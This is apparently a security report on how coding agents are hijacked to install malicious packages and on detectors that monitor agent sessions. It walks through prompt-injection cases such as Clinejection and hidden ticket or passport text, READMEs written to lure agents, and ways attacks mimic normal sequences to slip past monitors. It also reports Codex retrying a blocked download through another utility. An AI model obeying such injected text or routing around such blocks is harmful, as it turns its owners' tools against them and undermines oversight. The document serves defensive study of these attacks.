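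The standard measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and checked the recommended packages against lists from the registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

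The errors were often repeatable, which makes them useful to an attacker. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did.

These results are for models such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, which are several generations old. They also overstate how often anyone would have typed the wrong name into a package manager, because only 7% of the outputs included an explicit install command. The researchers got most of the names by asking the models which packages the code needed.

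Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of invented packages, about the same rate as for the best models in the original study. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found rates from 16.1% to 47.9% among eight of them.

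All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them. This seems uncommon so far. Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

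The models Churilov tested answered from memory. An agent that can search the registry might correct itself, so these rates don't measure how often agents install bad packages. But a search doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists.

Models also accept made-up package names from other people. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent npm package as real when asked for help with it. The package was supposedly for loading settings from a file. An agent can therefore miss a wrong package name in a README or a user's message.

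This is roughly what happened with `react-codeshift`. Eriksen traced the name to 47 skills written by a language model and added to a public repository in October 2025. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the skills, and 237 repositories contained the name by January 2026, when Eriksen registered it to keep attackers from taking it.

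After the first day, the empty package got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. That's plausible, but he published only five days of download numbers, and they don't identify who ran the command. The case shows that an invented name can spread well beyond the session that produced it, so an agent that later installs the package may be following its written instructions exactly.

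### Documentation written to persuade a model

An attacker can also publish a package and make it attractive to agents. ReversingLabs, which sells software-scanning tools, calls one such campaign PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributes them to a North Korean group.

The campaign used two layers of packages. The ones a developer or agent would choose offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Their dependencies included many popular packages and a few malicious ones, which stole secrets from the machine. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and changed their clean package to depend on it, so the clean package could keep its good reputation.

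The READMEs contained boasts about how well the packages did their jobs. From these boasts and the number of packages, Pezo infers that the real targets may have been coding agents looking for a package that fits their task exactly. Attackers can test such text on the same models their victims use, which they can't easily do with human victims.

There is little evidence that the campaign worked on agents. Pezo found one bot that said it had used one of the campaign's packages because the package had a function it needed. He also found a commit from February 2026 that added the same package to a crypto trading project and listed Claude Opus as co-author. The credit shows that the model helped with the commit, but not whether the model or the developer chose the package.

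A session like this would be hard to pick out from the trace, because the agent is working as it should when it finds a well-documented package for its task and installs it. An unknown-name rule would flag the clean package, but a reviewer who looked only at that package's code might approve it, since the malicious code is only in the dependencies. An age rule might not have helped either, because malicious versions of the main dependency had been on npm for more than four months by the time of the commit.

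### Instructions to install something

The most direct route to an unapproved install is indirect prompt injection. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort new issues in their GitHub repository. Issue titles, including those written by outsiders, went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, showed that an issue title could get Claude to install a package whose script ran the attacker's code. The attack worked in every attempt on Khan's copy of Cline's repository. An attacker could then have reached the credentials Cline used to publish its software, because the issue-sorting job shared a build cache with the release job.

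Khan published part of the resulting trace. The command installs from a git commit in what looks like Cline's own repository, and Claude's description of it mentions a helper package. Both look legitimate, but a rule for unlisted sources would still have flagged the command if it required every install to come from a registry.

Khan's result seems to conflict with one of Bagmar and Saraf's, in which every combination of harness and model refused to install a package when a program's error message told it to. But Khan's text arrived in the agent's opening prompt rather than in a program's output, and he tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Whether agents follow install instructions may depend on where the instructions appear.

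Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after getting no answer. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that the team removed the sorting job within 30 minutes but revoked the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change besides the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software. The release was available for about eight hours.

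Nobody has confirmed how the publisher got the token. Khan considers the sorting job the most obvious way in, but says it's unclear whether the attacker used it. His tests show that a hijacked agent can be made to install an attacker's package. The February release shows what a stolen publishing token allows, and its link to the attack he tested is likely but unproven.

The February release of Cline was a new version of a package its users already trusted. A lockfile, or a one-day wait before installing new releases, would have kept it out. On a machine that did install it, the logs would have shown one npm process starting another to install a package nobody had asked for. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a software security company, told The Hacker News that users should also notice when a package suddenly lacks its usual build provenance, a signed statement of where and how it was built.

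### What step 6 shows

On its own, step 6 shows that the agent added a package outside the lockfile and that new code may have run on the machine. The package name is new to the project, but the command doesn't show who chose it or give the package's age, dependencies or scripts, which the team can look up in the registry. If the package is a day old and has an install script, the team should treat the alert as urgent, though a package that a colleague published yesterday would look the same in the registry.

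The agent searched for credentials at steps 4 and 5, before the install, so this package can't have caused the search. It could have caused the outgoing connection at step 7.

The documentation page at step 3 makes injection possible, but agents constantly read documentation and then install what it recommends. As with file paths in a credential search, an investigator can learn more by looking for the package name in the text of the page:

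- If the name was already in the user's request or the project's files, the page probably isn't where the agent got it.
- If the name first appears in the page, the page is the likely source. That's still normal for installation instructions, but hidden text or a page about something unrelated would be strong evidence of an attack.
- If the name appears nowhere in what the agent had read, the model supplied it. Should the package also be newer than the model's training data, the model can't have remembered it, and the likeliest explanation is that somebody registered a name the model had invented.

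The last inference works only if the trace includes everything the agent read, including any skills.

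## Detectors that learn what normal agent sessions look like

The checks described so far are rules written in advance, such as raising an alert when an agent opens two credential stores after reading a web page. A team can also train a detector on recordings of past sessions, so that it learns what they have in common and flags sessions that differ.

### Written rules and learned norms

A detector that learns what normal sessions look like can catch attacks that a written rule misses because its author didn't foresee them, provided the attack makes the session look unusual. It also flags legitimate work that nobody has done before. If unsafe practices are common in the sessions it learns from, such as routine installs without review, it can learn to treat them as normal, while a rule would keep flagging them.

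If deployment sessions start to read an AWS key, somebody has to add an exception to a written rule. A learned detector adjusts once it has trained on enough new sessions, but it raises false alarms until then, and an update to the model or harness can suddenly change an agent's behavior. A learned detector's alerts are also harder to investigate because they may contain only a score, while a rule's alert includes the condition that triggered it.

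Of the four systems below, only TraceAegis builds its profile from normal sessions alone. The other three train on examples that include attacks, so they learn to separate those attacks from normal sessions. That's easier than recognising any departure from normal work, and success at it is weaker evidence that a detector will catch new kinds of attack.

### TraceAegis: checking order and meaning

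TraceAegis (Liu et al., October 2025) needs the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It doesn't need the prompts or the model's reasoning.

Their main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up the accepted symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find which departments fit the symptoms, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. A detector that memorised whole sequences would treat the two orders as different workflows.

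TraceAegis avoids this by giving each tool a level in a hierarchy. The keyword tool is at the top, the triage tool is below it, and the departments share the third level because they appear in either order. TraceAegis then splits each session into short units. Here, one unit is keywords, triage, orthopaedics, and the other is keywords, triage, psychiatry.

The order check compares the units of a new session with those from past sessions. If the agent contacts orthopaedics before looking up any keywords, no known unit matches and TraceAegis flags the session.

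A session that passes goes on to the meaning check. A language model has already used the normal sessions to write conditions for each unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. If a patient reports foot pain and the agent contacts the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal but the condition doesn't hold, so TraceAegis flags the session. The comparison allows extra or missing details, which prevents false alarms over wording but may let a harmful addition through.

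Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and another that files purchase requests for a car maker. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions contained sequences that don't occur in normal work, such as a search for sensitive files. The rest followed a familiar sequence but included illogical choices, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

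The paper's introduction gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for procurement. In the detailed results with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the two scores are swapped, with 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for procurement. The same model scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the sessions without TraceAegis.

The order check was the more dependable of the two in the procurement tests. TraceAegis caught all 150 sessions with unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models it used. It caught 130 of the 150 sessions with a familiar sequence but broken logic when it used DeepSeek-V3, but only 64 when it used Gemma, a smaller model.

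The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions per agent. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 raised false alarms in about 3% of normal clinic sessions and 7% of normal procurement sessions. At those rates, false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in deployments where attacks are rarer than in the test.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws. In one staged attack, a hidden payload in a repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted step-order anomalies. The researchers do not report the number of false alarms in this trial.

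All three agents follow nearly fixed workflows. A normal clinic session averages fewer than five tool calls, and the company's agent always starts and ends with a document. Coding agents don't work this way, and the hierarchy probably couldn't detect out-of-order tool calls in their sessions. TraceAegis requires each session to move down the levels or stay on the same one. If a coding agent reads a file, runs the tests and reads another file, the file reader and the test runner must share a level. After enough sessions, almost every tool would be on that level, and the order check would accept any order.

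In the running example, that would leave the meaning check to determine whether a failing build is a good reason to open `~/.aws/credentials`. Without the user's prompt, TraceAegis couldn't take into account that she had told the agent to use her AWS login.

The profile must also be built from uncompromised sessions. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has found between tools, so a compromised session among the normal examples could make the attacker's tool sequence permanently acceptable.

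### Which tools ran, or what the calls contained

A team training a detector must decide how much of each trace to keep. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that used only metadata with detectors that also used the text of the calls and responses.

Most of the tests used RAS-Eval, a public collection of sessions in which agents manage calendars, alarms, files and databases or search the web. Zavrak used 605 sessions without attacks and 3,797 in which an adversary had altered a tool's input, its output, or both.

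The metadata consisted of each tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from its arguments. To represent the content, Zavrak turned each call's arguments and response into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A graph neural network then received each session as a set of calls, with links between consecutive calls and between calls where text from one call's response reappeared in the other's arguments.

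Zavrak also tried simpler classifiers on the same embeddings, combined into one summary per session.

| Detector | Information | AUROC on RAS-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Content | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression | Content summary | 0.917 |
| Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | Content summary | 0.975 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Zavrak attributes the 0.640 score to a different graph network, which scored 0.891 with content, so the gap is large in either case.

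With metadata alone, the detector was not much better than guessing, and OpenTelemetry's default settings record roughly the same information. The content detectors used only the first 512 characters of each text, so their input would not have included an instruction near the bottom of a long web page.

The tree ensemble did best without any information about the order of calls, so a complicated model of the sequence isn't automatically better than a simple classifier with good text. Order could still help detect credential searches, because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed the values inside calls and left the sequence alone.

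The graph network often missed small changes. Its recall was 0.368 when the attacker had altered only a tool's input, compared with 0.869 when both input and output had changed. The lower figure is imprecise because it comes from 57 sessions in a single run. A plausible reason for the difficulty is that replacing one file path or package name with another barely changes the meaning of a call, so the install at step 6 of the running example could look much like any other install.

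Scores were also much lower on ATBench, a more varied collection with 999 usable sessions and 2,084 different tools. The graph network and the tree ensembles reached an AUROC of about 0.76 to 0.78. The best, a random forest, caught 61% of attacked sessions at its default threshold and flagged 21% of benign ones. Zavrak attributes the drop to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, which typically had two or three calls.

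A content detector could also have achieved the strong RAS-Eval result by learning to recognise one model's writing. Eight language models produced the honest sessions, but GLM-4-Flash produced all the attacked ones. Zavrak found that a session's metadata didn't reveal which model had produced it, but couldn't rule out that the content did.

Zavrak also tested whether pretraining on normal sessions helps. One version of a graph network trained on normal sessions before it saw any labelled attacks, and another trained only on the labelled data. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained version reached an AUROC of 0.686 and the other reached 0.800. With all the labels, they performed almost equally well. In this test, normal sessions couldn't replace examples of attacks, though they may be easy to collect.

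### How shared tasks inflate a score

Zavrak's most useful finding for anyone evaluating a detector concerns how researchers divide their data. They normally train on some of the sessions and test on the rest. If they divide the sessions at random, a detector can score well without recognising attacks:

1. RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, so each one accounts for about 55 sessions on average.
2. A random division puts sessions from almost every task in both the training set and the test set.
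3. Different tasks use different tools. A session that sets an alarm has a recognisable combination of tool names, and so does one that searches a database.
4. Suppose that nearly all the alarm sessions in training are attacked, while half the database sessions are honest. The detector can learn that alarm tools mean "attacked".
5. The alarm sessions in the test set come from the same task and are mostly attacked too, so the detector ranks them correctly.
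6. A new task has an unfamiliar combination of tools, or a different share of attacks, and the shortcut stops working.

Zavrak measured the effect by assigning each task entirely to either training or testing. For detectors that used metadata, AUROC fell from 0.898 under a random split to 0.640 when the tasks were separate. For detectors that used content, it fell from 0.992 to 0.891. Familiar tasks helped both kinds of detector, but those that used content lost much less performance on new tasks.

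The same thing can happen with a company's own logs. If ten sessions deal with the same broken build, a random split will probably put some of them on each side. A team should keep all sessions from one task together, and preferably all sessions from one project, because file names and dependencies also repeat within a project.

### A language model that distrusted everything

Another option is to give the whole trace to a language model and ask whether it shows an attack. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter security model for this purpose, which means training it further on new examples. The main training set had 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated.

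Fine-tuning raised the model's score on 70 multiple-choice security questions from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then gave it 30 workflow traces, half of them malicious, to label as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Actual trace | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The model labeled more benign traces than malicious ones as malicious. Counting "suspicious" as an alarm doesn't make it more useful, because it then raises an alarm for all 30 traces.

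Some of the false alarms were on ordinary work. The model labelled a workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report as data theft. It treated cloning a repository, running tests, building the software and deploying it to a staging server as an attempt to gain extra privileges. Yet when an agent read `/etc/passwd` and then made a web request to an attacker's site, the model labelled the trace only "suspicious".

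Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which focused on attacks. With so few benign workflows to learn from, the model may have learned to associate any series of actions with an attack. Del Rosario then tried a longer prompt, which told the model that most business workflows are benign and included one benign and one malicious example. The malicious example was almost identical to the `/etc/passwd` trace, but the overall results didn't change.

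This makes it unlikely that better instructions alone would fix this model. The mix of training data hasn't been shown to be the cause, because Del Rosario proposed retraining on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces but didn't report a result. The test also included only 15 benign traces. The model raised false alarms on 10 of them, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Even 40% would be too high for automatic blocking, and the model's high quiz score didn't predict this problem.

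### DriftNet: finding where the attack began

An investigator who receives an alert needs to know which content to distrust and which actions to undo. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a detector to provide this along with a verdict on the session. It labels every step as one of the following:

- **Benign:** the step serves the user's task.
- **Injection point:** the tool's result contains an instruction that the agent later follows.
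- **Hijacked:** the agent's action serves the attacker.
- **Failed injection:** the result contains an instruction that the agent refuses.

In one training example, a user asks a banking agent about a loan and its fees. The agent checks the credit score and account balance, which are benign steps. It also looks up the fees, and this step is the injection point because the result includes a fake policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside "audit" address. The agent then adds the address as a payment beneficiary, which is a hijacked step. If the documentation page in the running example contained the attacker's instructions, the correct labels would be injection point for step 3 and hijacked for steps 4 to 7.

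DriftNet embeds the text of each step, including the agent's stated reasoning and the tool's name, arguments and result. It adds four features that show whether the arguments contain email addresses, and whether those addresses or any web addresses are outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then compares each step with all earlier and later ones. It can therefore connect a harmful action with a result from several steps before, but a version that monitors live sessions couldn't use later steps.

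The data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a companion benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Of these, 5,536 contain successful attacks and 1,500 contain attacks that the agent resists. Another 1,500 are harmless sessions that look suspicious, such as one where a colleague asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address. These sessions are valuable because a detector that reacts to alarming words will flag them by mistake.

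DriftNet's test used 1,722 sessions on tasks that were not in the training data. The comparison detector was a logistic regression based on counts of surface features, such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

| Kind of session | Flagged by DriftNet | Flagged by the surface detector |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 763 of 775 | 449 of 775 |
| Resisted attack | 0 of 218 | 37 of 218 |
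| Honest but suspicious-looking | 6 of 204 | 17 of 204 |
| Other honest session | 8 of 525 | 47 of 525 |

DriftNet's F1 was 0.983, and it identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked sessions. Its advantage was greatest when the agent took only one or two hijacked steps before returning to the task. It caught 98.6% of those sessions, while the surface detector caught 11.1%. In the coding sessions, it caught 97.3% of attacks and flagged 3.1% of sessions without attacks.

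The researchers read all 26 errors. In nine of the twelve missed attacks, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests that the data was faulty rather than the detector. The hijacked actions in the missed attacks were often routine, such as running a test or printing a setting. False alarms in coding also came from routine work, including security patches and cleanup commands. In most of the errors, the detector predicted a probability near 0 or 1, so moving the alarm threshold wouldn't fix many of them.

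The high scores may depend on features of the synthetic data. Each session takes place at an invented company with a named user, and in four of the five domains, including coding, most of these settings appear in only one category of session. The researchers found that guessing the verdict from the setting alone was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common verdict. DriftNet's input includes the names, so it could use this pattern even though the tasks are new. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that the pattern can't explain the accuracy of the step labels, because a company's name doesn't indicate which step contains the injection.

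The agent's stated reasoning could explain some of that accuracy. A language model wrote each session to a set of instructions. After a successful injection, the reasoning had to show that the agent believed the planted text. When the agent resisted, it had to give a specific reason, and these explanations average 54 words. DriftNet may have labelled all 218 refusals correctly because the agent said it was refusing. Real agents don't always explain themselves so clearly, and the sample span for step 5 has no reasoning. None of the reported tests measures how well DriftNet does without the reasoning.

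Llama 3.3 70B generated every session used to train and test the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that their results don't establish whether DriftNet would work on another model's sessions or on real agent logs. They also didn't test it against attackers who know about it.

### What the test data can show about coding agents

An open-ended coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, try several fixes that fail, and install a library that the team has never used. The test data for these four systems contain little of this behavior.

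| Test data | Where the sessions came from | Work covered | Main obstacle to applying the result to coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Two agents running with purpose-built tools | Clinic triage and purchase requests | Almost fixed workflows |
| Zavrak: RAS-Eval | Honest sessions from eight models, attacks on one | 80 tasks, including file management | Few tasks, and attacks from a single model |
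| Zavrak: ATBench | A curated collection | Varied work with 2,084 tools | Typically two or three calls |
| Del Rosario | 30 hand-labelled traces | Mixed workflows, including software deployment | Too few traces to measure an error rate |
| DriftNet: AgentDrift | One model wrote each session, including the tool results | Five domains, including coding | Three to eleven steps, with no real tools running |

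TraceAegis makes a good case for learned norms where the work follows a fixed procedure. A company could use this approach for an agent that only sorts issues or prepares releases, even if it doesn't suit a general coding assistant. Zavrak's comparison supports a broader recommendation to record the content of calls and test on tasks the detector hasn't seen. The drop on ATBench is a reason to expect worse results when an agent has many tools and varied work.

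Del Rosario's test can't give a reliable error rate, but it shows that a model with extensive security knowledge can still misjudge a normal software deployment, which is directly relevant to coding agents.

AgentDrift is the only one of these collections with a dedicated coding category and labels for each step. But Llama wrote the results of the agents' commands, so no package manager or install script runs, and no other process opens a file. All the attacks also arrive in tool results, so the scores don't measure detection of cases like s1ngularity, where the malware supplied the agent's opening prompt.

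A more convincing test would use long sessions from real development work and hold back whole projects for testing. It would need many benign sessions in which agents read credentials, follow unfamiliar documentation and install new packages, since a detector is most likely to mistake these for attacks. It should also include sessions recorded after a change of model or harness, to show how quickly the learned norm goes out of date.

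## How far behaviour alone can show compromise

Better test data would give a team a more reliable estimate of how often its detector is wrong. A more basic question is whether a detector can detect compromise from behaviour alone. Behaviour here means the tools the agent called, their order and arguments, and the resulting processes, files and connections. It doesn't include what the user asked for, what the fetched page contained or who wrote the package.

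The case against relying on behaviour alone has four premises:

1. Honest work produces the same sequences of actions as an attack.
2. Compromised sessions are rare, so a detector with a small error rate still raises mostly false alarms.
3. An attacker can do harm with tools the agent may use, in an ordinary order.
4. Normal behaviour changes whenever the models, tools or tasks change.

If these premises hold, behaviour can make a session look suspicious but can't show that it's compromised. However, there is a reasonable objection to each premise, and some of these objections limit the conclusion.

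### An honest twin of the example session

Suppose hidden text on the documentation page hijacked the example session. In a second invented session, the user asks the agent to deploy the project to a new server at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

| Step | Hijacked session | Honest twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for a fix to a failing build | User asks for a deployment to AWS |
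| 2 | Reads `package.json` | Reads `package.json` |
| 3 | Fetches a documentation page | Fetches a deployment guide |
| 4 | Lists `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` | Lists both folders, because it needs an AWS login and the server's SSH key |
| 5 | Reads `~/.aws/credentials` | Reads the same file to find the right account |
| 6 | Installs `build-fix-helper`, absent from the lockfile | Installs Amazon's software development kit (SDK), also absent from the lockfile |
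| 7 | Posts data to a new host | Uploads the build to a new host |

Both sessions trigger the rule for credential searches at step 4, Arize's monitor at step 5 and the lockfile comparison at step 6. In both, host telemetry also shows a connection to an unfamiliar host.

A reviewer could probably tell the two sessions apart from the request and the package's publisher, but neither of these is behaviour. A deployment to AWS explains why the agent needs an AWS key, while a broken build doesn't, and Amazon publishes the package in the second session. The request doesn't always help. If hidden text had reached the agent during the deployment and changed only the upload address, the request would still explain every step, and the altered deployment would differ from the original only in who owned the server.

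*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a test that paired an AI agent with an ordinary program. Both ran the same script through the same shell, with the same pattern of connections, and only the remote service differed. Rules based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither, while a detector that also recognised the address of a language-model service flagged only the agent.

The researchers wanted to find agents that employees run without permission, so their test doesn't compare hijacked agents with uncompromised ones. They argue that what matters is whether the organisation has authorised the agent, since it only does what its user asks. That assumption fails for a hijacked agent, which may be authorised and still be following someone else's instructions.

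### Honest agents that set off attack alarms

There is now some field evidence that real agents behave like the twin. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, 2026) examines cases where coding agents, or programs they had started, triggered rules written to catch attackers. It covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines running Sophos security software. Among rules that block an action, those for credential access accounted for 56.2% of the hits, counted by machine, and those for suspicious ways of running code accounted for another 28.8%.

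The credential rule that fired most often detects programs that decrypt logins saved in a browser. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents, which decrypts browser data to automate a browsing session. The analysts thought this was almost certainly harmless, but that the rule should have fired.

In another case, Codex tried to install Python by downloading it from the official site with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. Sophos blocked the download. Codex retried with variations for ten minutes and then switched to a second utility, which Sophos also blocked. Analysts have long treated that kind of switch as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have stopped.

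These figures are shares of alerts, so they don't measure how many honest sessions set off a rule. Sophos also calls the work a first, short sample. In one unresolved case, Cursor, another coding agent, tried to write a script into the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. Sophos blocked the attempt, but the analysts couldn't confirm what the script was for.

The whole sequence of actions will sometimes separate honest work from an attack when single actions don't, but a case from July 2026 suggests that it won't always. Analysts at Elastic reconstructed several days of activity on a developer's Mac, ending in a Claude Code session with an option to bypass permission prompts. Programs under the agent logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and fetched its spending figures. They also opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet,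 and installed a background job to keep it running.

Several of Elastic's rules fired, but the whole chain of events was consistent with either a developer managing a personal dashboard remotely or an intruder setting up access. The analysts, who were working from endpoint records, recommend writing down both explanations when the evidence supports both. The user's request might have quickly shown which one was correct.

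Some alerts are justified even when nobody has hijacked the session. Exposing a laptop to the internet is risky whoever decided to do it, and a company may want to block it every time, which is a good reason to keep a rule against it. But such a rule limits what agents may do, and an alert from it doesn't show that anybody hijacked the session.

### Rare attacks and mostly false alarms

Suppose an organisation runs 100,000 agent sessions and 10 of them are compromised. This rate is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If $\pi$ is the share of compromised sessions, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

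$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The best detector in Zavrak's main test, a tree ensemble that judged sessions from tasks it hadn't trained on, had a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071. With those rates, the organisation gets:

- $10 \times 0.927 \approx 9$ true alarms;
- $99{,}990 \times 0.071 \approx 7{,}100$ false alarms.

Precision is about 0.13%, or one true alarm in roughly 770. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the team would need almost 1,200 hours to find nine attacks.

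The same detector would have a precision of about 99% on its own test data, where attacked sessions outnumber honest ones by more than six to one. Only the share of attacks differs between this calculation and the previous one.

Catching more attacks hardly helps. With perfect recall, precision rises from 0.13% to 0.14%. Nearly everything depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision at a recall of 0.927 |
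|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 7,100 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 48% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the detector can raise at most about one false alarm per 100,000 uncompromised sessions. To meet that limit, Zavrak's detector would have to produce about 7,000 times fewer false alarms.

Papers usually report AUROC first, but it can hide this problem. A random forest in the same test had an AUROC of 0.974, close to the best detector's 0.975. At the standard threshold, the forest flagged 19.1% of honest sessions, which would mean about 19,100 false alarms in every 100,000 honest sessions.

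Security researchers have known about the base-rate problem since at least the late 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He grouped the records into events of ten. With a recall of 0.7 and one false alarm per 100,000 events, 58% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion.

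Axelsson also cites studies suggesting that people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. His rate of intrusions was a guess too, and he counted events rather than sessions, so it's partly a coincidence that both calculations give one in 100,000.

The precision of Zavrak's detector depends heavily on how many sessions are compromised. If one session in 100 were compromised, a hundred times as many as assumed, its precision would be about 12%. That would be usable for some teams, but most alarms would still be false. If investigators examined only machines that had installed a known malicious package, and half the sessions there were compromised, the detector's precision would be 93%. A detector that is nearly useless for monitoring all sessions can therefore still be good for sorting sessions after a breach, if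 its error rates are no worse on those sessions.

False alarms also repeat. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that false positives in production usually come from legitimate work that looks like an attack, such as installs, updates and developer builds. The 7,100 alarms might come from a few dozen habits, and a team could write an exception for each, but every exception leaves a gap. If the team exempts credential reads during AWS deployments, the same reads in a hijacked deployment will not raise an alarm.

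It's also hard to show that a detector has reached the required false-alarm rate. If it raises no false alarms in $n$ independent honest sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 300,000 honest sessions with no false alarms. Zavrak had 605 honest sessions, so even with no false alarms, the upper limit would have been about 0.5%.

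### Harm through permitted tools

Some attacks involve no forbidden or unusual tool, so the detector can miss them, which makes its false alarms harder to accept. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (Park, 2026) calls one group of these attacks "return-to-tool". In these attacks, hidden instructions in something the agent reads cause it to use its own approved tools against the organisation it works for.

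Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes an agent that sorts a business's support tickets and can query its database. The agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and posts the business's login tokens in a public comment thread. In a second case, an agent reads a ticket and encrypts every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has. A third agent checks identity documents, and text hidden in a passport image leads it to disclose other customers' records.

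In each case the agent uses its own account and normal permissions. Firewalls register the incoming content as ordinary text. No new program starts, so a monitor that watches for new processes reports nothing. Database permissions don't stop the token theft either, because they typically control which tables an agent can use, not which rows it should read.

These are research demonstrations from a company that sells security products, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. Park notes that a vulnerable database connector of the kind involved had more than 100,000 downloads before its removal in early 2026. Download counts don't measure how many agents were exposed or attacked.

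Park also claims that conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag, which seems too strong. A ticket-sorting agent that rewrites every row of the customer table is doing something very unusual, even if it's allowed to. Login tokens often have a recognisable format, so a filter on outgoing comments could block them.

The passport case is harder to dismiss because reading customer records is that agent's job, and one record looks much like another. A monitor could catch the leak only if it had information about whose record the agent needed for the current task. An agent that chooses an attacker's preferred library from the approved list poses the same problem. In both cases, the action is harmful because it serves the attacker's interests, but it may look completely normal.

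### Attacks that follow a normal sequence

Researchers faced a similar problem with conventional programs in the 1990s. They built detectors that watched system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. During training, a detector stored every short sequence of calls that a program made. It then raised an alarm at any sequence it hadn't stored.

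Other researchers then showed that an attack could follow a stored sequence of system calls and still do damage by changing their arguments, for example to open a different file. They called this mimicry. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues responded in *Anomalous System Call Detection* (2006) by checking the arguments of each call and ignoring the order of the calls.

One of their checks concerns the length of text such as file names, because attacks of the time often passed very long strings to a program. If the usual lengths have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a longer string of length $l$ gets the score

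$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2},$$

and a low score means that the string is suspicious. Strings no longer than the mean get a score of 1.

If a program's file names average 30 characters with a variance of 100, a name of 400 characters scores $100/370^2$, or about 0.0007, and stands out. But `/home/dev/.aws/credentials` has only 26 characters, so it scores 1, and a check designed for one kind of attack can therefore rate the theft of a key as perfectly normal.

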